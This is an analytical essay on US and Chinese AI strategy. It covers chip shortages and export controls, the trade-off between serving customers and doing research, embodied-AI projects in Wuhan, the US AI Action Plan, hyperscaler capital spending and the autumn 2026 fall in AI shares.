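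In November DeepSeek began limiting free use of its chatbot and told users it was short of computing power. Some people reached their daily limit in less than two hours, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The limits didn't apply to software developers, who pay by usage. *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (冀, 2026) cites an industry view that DeepSeek may have to choose between training, paid service and free chat. Some users said they would gladly pay, but DeepSeek didn't offer a subscription.

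Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. This is weaker evidence of a chip shortage, because a person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better American safeguards against copying by distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

### When serving customers pays for research

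Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, with 60,000 serving customers and 40,000 doing research. Demand grows, and the company moves 20,000 chips from research to serving customers. If it can't get more chips, research will have only 20,000 for as long as the new customers stay.

Now suppose the company can buy chips, and each chip it moved earns enough profit every year to buy half a new one. The 20,000 moved chips then pay for 10,000 new ones a year. If all the new chips go to research, research is back at 40,000 chips after two years.

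| Years after the move | Research chips if supply is capped | Research chips if profits buy more | Research lost so far in the growing company (chip-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 0 |

A chip-year is one chip working for one year. The last column assumes that new chips arrive steadily. After two years, the researchers have as many chips as they started with, but have missed 20,000 chip-years of work, which they don't make up until the end of the fourth year. A laboratory that expected to reach AGI in three years would therefore do better to leave the chips in research, even if its customers paid well.

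Serving customers helps research only if the company can use the profits to get more chips and gives those chips to its researchers. If each chip moved from research to serving customers adds a tenth of a research chip a year instead of half, research takes ten years to return to its original capacity and 20 to make up the lost work, and the original chips would be obsolete long before then.

This condition can also fail when a company attracts more customers, because its new chips may have to serve them too. 冀 reports that weekly use of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a website that connects developers to many companies' models, rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. OpenRouter handles only some of DeepSeek's traffic, but few companies could nearly quadruple their supply of chips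 in two months.

### Chips made in China

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips, but far too few to replace Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The share could fall even if Huawei's output doesn't, since Nvidia is growing too. Feith, in a statement published by the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI compute as the United States. Feith also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

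In July, people who work with Huawei's chips similarly put them about two generations behind the leading ones, Alvin Graylin reports in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts from an AI conference in Shanghai (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Engineers also have to spend time adapting their models to run on Huawei's chips, which leaves less time for improving the models.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining many of them together. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 chips to work like one very large computer. Graylin thinks this is an expensive but workable way to train models, and much less useful for lowering the cost of answering each question. Paul Triolo, who saw the same machine, expects it to suit heavy customer use as well. He thinks developers such as Moonshot would first use Huawei's chips to run models for customers, and keep their largest training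 runs on Nvidia's. Z.AI has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips, which shows that training on Chinese chips is possible, but not that it is as fast or as cheap as on Nvidia's.

Chip design is also slow to respond to what developers need. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked Lin what AI models would look like in three years, because a new chip takes about that long to develop. Lin didn't dare to commit to an answer. The basic design of the models hardly changed in that time, and Lin now regrets the missed chance.

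For their most advanced models, Chinese developers have therefore relied mostly on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, which they access through partners abroad. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with restricted Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), whose headline states the accusation as fact.

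### The American rule on rented chips

On 19 November 2026 the United States began restricting the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that has its headquarters in China or whose parent does. The threshold for "significant" is based on total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts it at roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so a customer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its order between them.

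Operators that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government now also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

The rule restricts applications as well as AGI research, though it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to shoppers. Its threshold depends on how much compute a Chinese company uses, and a cluster used to answer customers' questions can exceed it as easily as one used to train a frontier model. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, announced it as a measure on access to "American Super Intelligence Technology" (BIS, 2026).

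Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of his company's next models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Chan Ho-him, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, Associated Press, 2026).

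A company that loses a third of its chips could lose much more than a third of its research capacity. If the company in the earlier example lost a third of its 100,000 chips but kept 60,000 serving customers, the number left for research would fall from 40,000 to fewer than 7,000. It could protect research by turning away free users, as DeepSeek has begun to do, but then the public would have less access to AI.

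Moonshot's estimate of the damage is the most specific, though it comes only from unnamed people. They told The Business Times that the company expected its major releases to come 12 or more months apart, instead of six, if it lost all access to overseas compute. That hasn't happened yet, and operators may still get licences. But Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International.

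Suppose that on release day, each new Moonshot model matches the best American models from three months earlier. With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest model is three to nine months behind, and six on average. With a release every 12 months, it is three to 15 months behind, and nine on average. This assumes a company with less compute can still come within three months on release day, which is probably optimistic.

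Most users could keep using an older model during such a delay, but they would notice if Moonshot ran out of chips to run it.

Chips didn't become scarcer everywhere. The Business Times reports that the price of renting Nvidia's B300, a recent Blackwell chip, fell 7 percent in November, to $7.19 an hour, and that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. At that price, Moonshot's $150 million would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year. Both the money and the chips were available, but American policy stood in the way of the deal.

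Before the rule, Carnegie Endowment (2026) gave reasons not to restrict rented chips. Renting lets the American government see what Chinese technology companies are doing, keeps American cloud companies in the market and gives Washington leverage for later. Washington has this leverage because an operator can cut off a rented chip but not one in Shenzhen. It has now started to use that leverage, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason not to depend on rented chips again. Lau expects all Chinese developers to rely on domestic chips in the longer run.

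Supporters of the controls can reply that Chinese companies were going to replace Nvidia as soon as they could anyway, and that several years of delay are worth having. Graylin judged in July that the controls were doing real harm to frontier research but "losing ground more broadly" as Chinese companies adapted. At that time, though, the main way they adapted was by renting chips abroad, and Triolo predicted that Chinese developers would soon have more access to Nvidia chips outside China. The November rule makes that prediction much less likely to come true.

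### Weak sales at home

Low revenue at home would limit how many chips many Chinese developers could buy, even if supply were unlimited. Yao Shunyu, who moved from OpenAI to Tencent, said at the January discussion that American businesses were more willing to pay for AI than Chinese ones. A well-paid engineer with ten tasks a day will pay a lot for a model that gets nine right instead of five, because correcting mistakes takes time. Lin noted that programmers in China used AI much less than those in America.

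Graylin found a similar pattern in July. Chinese customers paid for AI that makes videos, but text chatbots and general assistants brought in little revenue, and developers' growth came increasingly from abroad. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

The chip shortage may partly explain the 10 percent revenue figure, since a company can't sell subscriptions it has no chips to serve. If Lin is right that the United States has 10 to 100 times as much compute, Chinese firms may earn as much per chip as American ones. This comparison is rough, because Lin was comparing countries, while Epoch AI was comparing a handful of companies.

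Some Chinese companies also have plenty of money. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent from a year earlier to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and Chan Ho-him reports that a large part of its AI revenue comes from China. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) in October. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that AGI was the goal, that some of today's business opportunities were mere "sesame seeds", and that compute was the team's real constraint.

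DeepSeek, then, is mainly short of chips. A smaller developer without famous investors may well be short of both chips and money, and would need paying customers before it could use any new supply of chips.

Releasing open-weight models is one way around the shortage, because customers can run them on their own chips. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which low prices and open release bring in users, who adapt and improve the models, which attracts more users. By March 2026, developers had published more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. But someone who runs Qwen on their own computer may pay Alibaba nothing and send it no data, so open release does little to fund the next training run.

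### Does scarcity slow research or improve it?

Lin distinguished "rich" innovation, in which laboratories can waste chips on ideas that may not work, from "poor" innovation, in which they have to make their algorithms and computer systems more efficient. Rich laboratories have less reason to do this, and Lin thought the pressure on poor ones might turn out to be an advantage. But he gave a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within three to five years, and called that optimistic.

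Z.AI's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, may be an example of useful efficiency. It has 750 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If so, it should be much cheaper to run than those models. Tang argued in January that everyone should measure progress by how much intelligence each extra unit of resources adds, and called sheer size the stupidest way to improve a model.

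Distillation makes it harder to know how much of this efficiency comes from scarcity. In September Anthropic said it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. According to The News International, DeepSeek's own researchers estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models and would be nine months behind if they lost access to distillation entirely. This suggests that distillation saves DeepSeek three to six months, but that it could stay within a year of the frontier without it.

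Efficient methods developed in China also spread to other countries. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a way to train the same model with half the chips, an American laboratory with ten times as many chips can use it too and still have ten times the effective compute. Chip scarcity helps a country catch up only if its rivals ignore its discoveries or have run out of good uses for extra chips.

Chip scarcity may also discourage the riskiest research. Yao observed that Chinese teams were excellent at improving a method once someone had shown that it worked, but invested far less in unproven ideas, such as giving models long-term memory. Yao attributed this mainly to culture, but a team that can run only ten experiments a month also has more reason to choose safe ones than a team that can run 1,000.

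Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that chip scarcity hurts them on balance. If scarcity helped, they could create it by buying fewer chips, but Alibaba raised its capital spending by 60 percent in a year and Moonshot promised to expand its capacity at full speed. Scarcity probably does have one benefit, which is that it makes good models cheaper to run. That helps a hospital or a small factory more than it helps a laboratory trying to reach AGI first. American chip controls may therefore be pushing China further towards an applications-first strategy.

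### What developers learn from their users

The chip example leaves out what researchers might learn from serving customers. If customers' use of a model helps make the next one better, the chips that serve them also contribute to research, and the loss to research is smaller than 20,000 chips.

There is good evidence for a modest version of this. Yao said that Cursor, an American programming tool, was already training on its users' data every few hours. Tencent can watch thousands of its own engineers write and correct code, which Yao thought far more valuable than examples a startup pays people to invent. Lin said that developers used to need carefully cleaned data to fix a weakness in a model, but could now often fix it with customers' questions and a little extra training.

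However, these improvements are mostly in tasks customers already bring. A model that learns how Tencent's engineers fix a payment system will get better at fixing payment systems, but it may not get better at physics. Yao also pointed out that most consumers don't need a model that can follow advanced mathematics. Knowing the weather and what the user's family likes helps more in answering "What should I eat today?" Lin warned that talking with people doesn't necessarily make a model smarter, and that a longer conversation often makes it worse.

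Lin expected more from AI that acts in the physical world. In drug research, for example, an AI can propose a molecule on a computer, but somebody still has to make and test it, often by hand. A robot that ran the experiment and sent back the result would let the AI learn from its mistakes. Lin thought tasks confined to a screen might be solved within the year, and expected the interesting work of the next three to five years to combine AI agents with robots.

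### Wuhan's two projects

The boldest attempt to learn from use covers a whole city. In *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET report, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) describe two projects in Wuhan that they see as a test of a different route to AGI. Both are in the same high-tech zone and have backing from research groups in Beijing.

The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences started one of them in 2021 with Huawei and the zone's government. They planned a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The platform includes Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data and has a claimed 100 billion parameters. A local computing centre hosts the model and sells computing to businesses. The developers plan for the model to improve as it is used in new situations in factories and offices.

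The other project is a "large-scale social simulator", a computer model of a society in which millions of artificial people interact. Peking University set up an institute in Wuhan in 2022 to build it. The chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, a former professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The Beijing institute's slogan, "small data, big tasks", reflects its disagreement with developers who train ever-larger models on ever more text.

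City officials are supposed to use the simulator to test policies before trying them on real people, for instance by closing a simulated bridge to see where the traffic goes. Zhu has said that it combines data on individuals, groups and public services, and that its uses include early warnings and monitoring population movements. Hannas and colleagues worry that an AI trained on the Communist Party's values would govern people while learning from them. Unlike chatbot customers, who can stop using the product, Wuhan residents can't easily keep their data out of the simulator.

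Supporters of embodied AI argue that text gives an AI only a second-hand account of the world. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and finds out immediately when a guess is wrong. They think a machine that acts, sees what happens and tries again could get an endless supply of such lessons and share them with other machines. CSET names several leading Chinese scientists who hold this view, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu.

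But the two Wuhan projects only partly fit this argument. The simulator's artificial people exist only in a program, so an AI that learns from them partly learns the programmers' assumptions about human behaviour. A simulated crowd may respond sensibly to a closed bridge but not as real drivers would. Real businesses do use the Institute of Automation's platform, but much of that use may do nothing to improve it. For example, one company uses Wuhan's computers to study genes, and a university uses them to interpret satellite images. Neither job improves a general model unless somebody uses the results to train it.

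The platform's name is also weak evidence that AGI was the original aim. It contains the same ambiguous phrase as the national plans, 通用人工智能, which in 2021 could easily have meant AI with many uses. Hannas and colleagues translate the full goal as "autonomously controllable AGI", but "autonomously controllable" (自主可控) is a stock phrase in Chinese policy for technology whose supply foreigners can't cut off.

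### Has embodied AI produced general ability?

Most of the numbers from Wuhan measure computing capacity or customers. The city's AI computing centre grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). By September 2024 the centre reportedly served 300 companies and had helped develop more than 200 AI products and services, and a local newspaper counted more than 1,000 companies in the city using AI. If these figures are right, Wuhan has had some success at diffusion, but they don't show that the AI became more intelligent as a result.

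In late 2024, Wuhan's supercomputing centre ranked first in the world at one task in an international test and second at another. The test measures how quickly a computer searches a network of connections, a task like finding the shortest route between two towns on an enormous map. An AGI might need that speed, but a very fast computer can still run a very limited program.

The developers have made larger claims about the AI itself. Zidong Taichu is said to reason more like a human, and a Chinese news article said that a related simulator could accurately predict how public opinion spreads. Hannas and colleagues report these claims but cite no test of general ability to support them. Their report is from May 2025, so better results may have appeared since. Even if the simulator can predict public opinion accurately, that is a narrow skill and wouldn't show general ability.

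Robots offer a more direct test of the idea, and so far their hardware is much better than their training. Graylin estimates that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, produced 5,000 to 10,000 full humanoids and 30,000 to 40,000 four-legged robots in 2025. But Unitree did limited work on software and training, and Graylin says the industry's real difficulty is teaching robots to handle objects. He recommends judging China's embodied AI by its software rather than by the number of robots shipped.

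Good evidence for the embodied route to AGI would require comparing two similar models, one that learns from robots in several factories and one that gets the same amount of extra training on text and video. Researchers would then test both on tasks that neither had practised. If the robot-trained model learned to stack dishes faster because it had folded towels, that would show useful but limited transfer. If it also became better at planning a budget or finding a fault in an argument, the case for the embodied route would be much stronger.

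None of the results from Wuhan or from Chinese robot makers described here comes close to that. China's most capable general models, such as those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, are large language models, which supporters of embodied AI consider insufficient. That doesn't prove the supporters wrong, because language models also looked unimpressive for years and have received far more money. But a government can't yet count its factory robots as progress towards AGI.

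The embodied route doesn't avoid the chip shortage either. Graylin thinks the software and training that Chinese robots lack are the part of the industry most exposed to American restrictions. Even if a robot learns all day in a warehouse, training its next model requires chips, which Chinese developers would have to divert from serving customers or from other research.

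## The United States: the federal plan and the data-centre boom

The US federal government hasn't written an AGI-first strategy. Its main policy document, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), doesn't contain the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". Many people conclude that the United States has such a strategy because American companies are buying advanced chips on a scale that no Chinese developer can match.

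### What the Action Plan asks for

The White House begins its AI plan by declaring that the country is in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compares to the space race. Unlike the space race, this one has no fixed endpoint. The winner is whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem", which covers chips, models and the applications built on them. A country could win by that measure without AGI, and might lose if it built AGI in a secret laboratory but sold nothing.

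On adoption, the White House seems closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to the advocates of a sprint. It sees the bottleneck as less the supply of models and tools than their "limited and slow adoption" by large organisations. In the summary on its *America's AI Action Plan* website, it writes that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". It singles out health care, where many people distrust AI, the rules are complex and there are no clear standards for managing the risks. It wants regulators to let firms test AI quickly in return for sharing the results, and it wants national projects to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Federal agencies are supposed to offer frontier language models, with training, to every employee whose work could benefit.

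The White House also insists that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". It wants public money for research into methods that could replace today's, and it wants intelligence agencies to watch foreign frontier projects. But it doesn't rank this goal above adoption or give it a date. It sets no target for adoption either, so nobody will be able to check in 2030 whether American adoption went as planned. China's State Council did set numerical targets for 2027 and 2030, although they are unclear.

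The White House strongly supports open-weight models, mainly because many firms and agencies hold sensitive data that they can't send to another company's servers. They can download an open-weight model and run it on their own. The White House also wants a financial market for compute. A start-up that needs a lot of chips must often sign a long contract with a large cloud company, and a spot market would let it rent them for a week.

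The plan's data-centre proposals would help both strategies because none of them depends on whether a building will train models or serve customers. The White House wants to exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, open federal land to them, keep existing power plants running and connect new ones faster. These proposals are in the plan's second part, which is reproduced in AGORA's database of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

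The White House wants the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to compute in a national emergency. This proposal loosely resembles the Manhattan Project plan of 2024, but the commission behind that plan wanted priority for an AGI programme at all times.

### Two views of selling chips to China

The Biden administration came closer to AGI-first thinking, at least in its policy towards China. In October 2022 it sharply restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Transformer reports that concern about AGI was part of the reason, and that this concern grew among senior officials after ChatGPT's release a month later. They came to accept the case for a sprint, including its premise that AGI was imminent.

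Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. On that view, refusing to sell a chip can be a mistake, because the customer may turn to Huawei and never come back. The Action Plan therefore proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and applications to allies, though it also calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on rivals.

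Companies with commercial interests at stake supported both views. Transformer notes that Anthropic, which wanted tighter controls, shared the Biden administration's outlook, while Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips, agreed with Sacks. These interests are a reason to check each side's predictions against events. Krishnan's claim of "proven wrong" already looks premature, because models have improved so much since 2025.

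### What the government has done since

The administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but Brookings reports that Beijing then limited imports to protect its own chip industry. Sacks had hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, and Beijing seems to have recognised that they might.

By November 2026 the administration was tightening controls again, with the rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule's announcement referred to superintelligence, so the term has now entered federal policy. As of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

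The closest thing the United States has to a national AI project is for science. In a November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, Trump compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order requires the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers with the government's scientific data so that AI can speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy and new materials. Better scientific AI might contribute to AGI, but the order doesn't make AGI the goal. The government has also introduced standards for AI agents, which Brookings expects will help developers build and secure agents. These standards mainly help businesses that want to use agents.

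Federal policy therefore contains only part of an AGI-first strategy. The government tries to slow a rival's frontier research, but it has no programme to reach AGI and leaves that work to companies. Its published priorities are closer to applications-first, though it is less explicit about this than China's government. Its chip controls, viewed alone, could easily give the impression that it puts AGI first.

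### Private money and public money

In March 2026, Brookings put the year's planned AI spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. By the end of October, the four companies expected to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Chang calculates that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*).

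| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Federal spending is tiny by comparison. The White House attached no sums to the Action Plan, and for skills it mostly tells departments to use money they already have. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The four companies now spend that much in less than a day. If the government spent ten times as much, $18 billion a year, on adoption, skills and research together, that would still be about 2.5 percent of the companies' capital spending.

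This doesn't mean that the country spends 40 times as much on AGI as on applications. Private firms also pay for most adoption, as when a hospital trains its own nurses to use new software. Much of the data-centre money also supports applications.

The $720–740 billion includes data centres in many other countries and Amazon's warehouses. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* estimates that about three quarters of capital spending by five large cloud companies goes to AI infrastructure. At that rate, the four companies would spend about $550 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026.

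Some of the increase also pays for higher prices rather than more computing. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of the company's budget to more expensive memory chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*.

The companies have promised far more for later years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have together committed over $3 trillion to future leases and purchases, according to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Alphabet's commitments alone exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. These sums include items that have little to do with data centres, such as content licences and parts for Meta's consumer devices.

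### Why data-centre spending isn't AGI spending

Brookings describes the new data centres as an attempt to create AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and some of the people paying for them hope for that. But the same chips can train models or serve customers, so a construction budget can't show how much money is going towards AGI.

The companies talk to investors mostly about customers. Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in the third-quarter results from Amazon and Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that customers who pay for AI also buy more ordinary storage and computing. Meta said that its AI system Muse was very expensive to run and that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Those inference costs would matter less if Meta were building data centres only to train better models. Companies have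 good reason to talk about sales on a call with shareholders, so how often they mention superintelligence there is weak evidence of their long-term aims.

Demand is better evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that demand for AI capacity from customers and the companies' own projects exceeded supply, and that the industry expected inference to eventually bring in more revenue than training. In the quarter that ended in September, revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, rose 48 percent to $33.2 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). Some of Azure's customers are AI developers who rent chips to train their own models, so not all of this growth comes from applications.

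Even a modest share of the four companies' $550 billion would be a lot of money for AGI research. Just over a fifth of it, spent on training and experiments, would match the $120 billion that the original Manhattan Project would cost if scaled to today's economy. But companies also train frontier models to sell them. A new model that writes better code is both a product and a possible step towards AGI, so its cost cannot be divided between the two.

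The length of the contracts also suggests that the companies aren't betting only on AGI by a particular date. Meta has more than $800 billion in commitments. Nearly half of that is for data-centre leases that haven't started yet, the longest of which last 30 years. A company that cared only about reaching AGI by 2030 would have no reason to promise rent into the 2050s. Meta will need customers for all those years, whether or not AGI arrives.

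### Schmidt and Xu's criticism

In August 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Selina Xu argued in the New York Times that Silicon Valley had become too fixated on AGI (quoted in SFist, 2025). They wrote that nobody knows how soon AGI will come, and that the obsession with it alienates the public and distracts companies from using the AI they already have. They warned that the country therefore "risks falling behind China". Chinese farmers were already holding competitions to see who could use AI to improve harvests, and Schmidt and Xu asked why American farmers weren't. They also cited an estimate that training a single model could cost $100 billion in the coming years.

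Schmidt was a surprising person to say this. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* credits him with doing more than anyone to spread the belief in Washington that AGI is near and that whoever reaches it first will probably win. In April 2025 he had predicted that AGI would arrive within three to five years (Fortune, 2025). By December he was again stressing its importance, writing in *How the U.S. Can Lead* (Schmidt, 2025) that AGI could shift the global balance of power, though he described it as one of several overlapping contests.

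These positions are compatible, since someone can think that AGI is a few years away and still want farmers to use today's AI in the meantime. The August article is therefore a warning about emphasis and a weak basis for giving up frontier research. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) reports on two analysts who went further, calling the race to AGI a race "toward a myth" and wanting at least as much investment in adoption.

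The criticism fits parts of Silicon Valley better than it does the government. A month before the article appeared, the White House had named slow adoption as the bottleneck. Graylin similarly complains that the United States invests in an arms race and a race to a single benchmark, while China competes to win users for its technology. That was a fair description of the thinking behind the chip controls, but the Action Plan's export packages are also meant to win users.

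CSET agreed that American companies concentrate too narrowly on large language models, but objected that Schmidt had misread China, which funds several routes to AGI while it spreads applications. It recommended that the United States also support several approaches instead of shifting entirely from AGI to applications. This is sensible advice for a government with a research budget, but less useful for changing what companies do, since backing the alternatives with national resources, as CSET advised, would require far more public money than Washington now spends.

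SFist also warned that investors might lose interest without a goal as grand as AGI. If the hope of AGI persuades them to pay for data centres that also run software for farms and clinics, the fixation on AGI subsidises applications. That subsidy ends if investors stop believing in AGI before the applications pay for themselves.

Events since August 2025 have partly weakened Schmidt and Xu's argument. If American developers had stopped at the models of that summer, they would probably not have found the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. Better models have also made new uses practical, such as programming jobs that would take a person a day. Growth in cloud revenue suggests that companies didn't neglect paying customers while they pursued AGI. Survey results also still conflict on whether China uses AI more than the United States does.

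Schmidt and Xu were right to worry about the public. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. The poll doesn't show that talk of AGI caused this, since people may be more worried about their jobs or electricity bills. But the White House itself lists distrust among the reasons health care has been slow to adopt AI, so a strategy that frightens patients could make today's AI harder to use.

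### Does the boom crowd out other activity?

Brookings asks whether data centres are taking resources from other kinds of AI development and from the rest of the economy. This could hurt an applications-first strategy, because factories need the same electricity, loans and electricians to install new machines. But widespread use of AI, such as in every clinic in the country, also requires data centres, so not all of the demand for them comes from pursuing AGI.

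Data centres clearly compete for memory chips with laptops, phones and hospital equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that the rise in memory prices that affected Microsoft's budget also pushed up Meta's spending forecast. A cloud company can pay the higher price more easily than a school that wants to replace its old computers.

Extra demand for electricity can push bills up or down. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its power lines and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the lines cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a new data centre raises sales by a fifth and needs no new lines, the cost falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year to connect it, the cost rises to 10.8 cents, and households pay more unless the utility charges the data centre for the difference.

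Wiser and colleagues found in *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025) that growth in demand tended to hold down a state's average prices between 2019 and 2024. But Monitoring Analytics, the independent monitor of PJM, the largest American electricity market, calculated in 2025 that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to one year's payments for reserving power-plant capacity. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 65 million people in PJM's region, though businesses pay part of it. The two findings are consistent if spare capacity kept costs down for years and then ran short. Both cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and stream films, and neither isolates the cost of training frontier models.

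Grid connections may become a tighter limit than electricity prices. In a conversation that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Schmidt described a 92-gigawatt power problem facing American data centres, roughly the output of 92 large nuclear reactors. The White House blames decades of stagnation in power generation. A factory that wants to replace its gas furnace with an electric one may have to wait behind a data centre for new power lines. A count of such delays would be a more useful measure of how much the boom is slowing ordinary industry than a national average of electricity prices.

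The evidence of a conflict over labour is mostly a forecast of shortages. The White House wants to train more electricians and heating and cooling technicians because data centres need them. Until the trainees finish, hiring an electrician for a data centre takes one away from other work. The conflict should ease later, because electricians can move from data centres to other jobs, such as rewiring factories.

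The companies used to pay for most of their investment out of profits, so their shareholders probably gave up the most money. This is changing. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investments, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. They can borrow to cover the gap, but they then compete with other borrowers. A hospital borrowing for a new records system could then pay more interest, though the effect is hard to measure because so much else affects interest rates.

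Crowding out is therefore real for memory chips and, in at least one large region, for electricity. It is plausible but poorly measured for loans, skilled labour and grid connections. The government could reduce crowding out without choosing between AGI and applications, for example by making data centres pay for the power lines they need.

### The fall in AI shares

AI-related shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after publishing its third-quarter results, according to InternetUA. Amazon fell by about 7 percent and Meta by about 10 percent. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, ending about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according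 to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026).

According to Reuters, investors worried about the financing of AI, the returns on it and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which might slow the construction of data centres (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026). Some of the bad news was about older businesses. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and sales at Amazon's own online shops rose by only 2 percent, partly because a big annual sale had moved to an earlier quarter. These businesses help pay for the data centres, so even investors who were optimistic about AI had reason to care about them.

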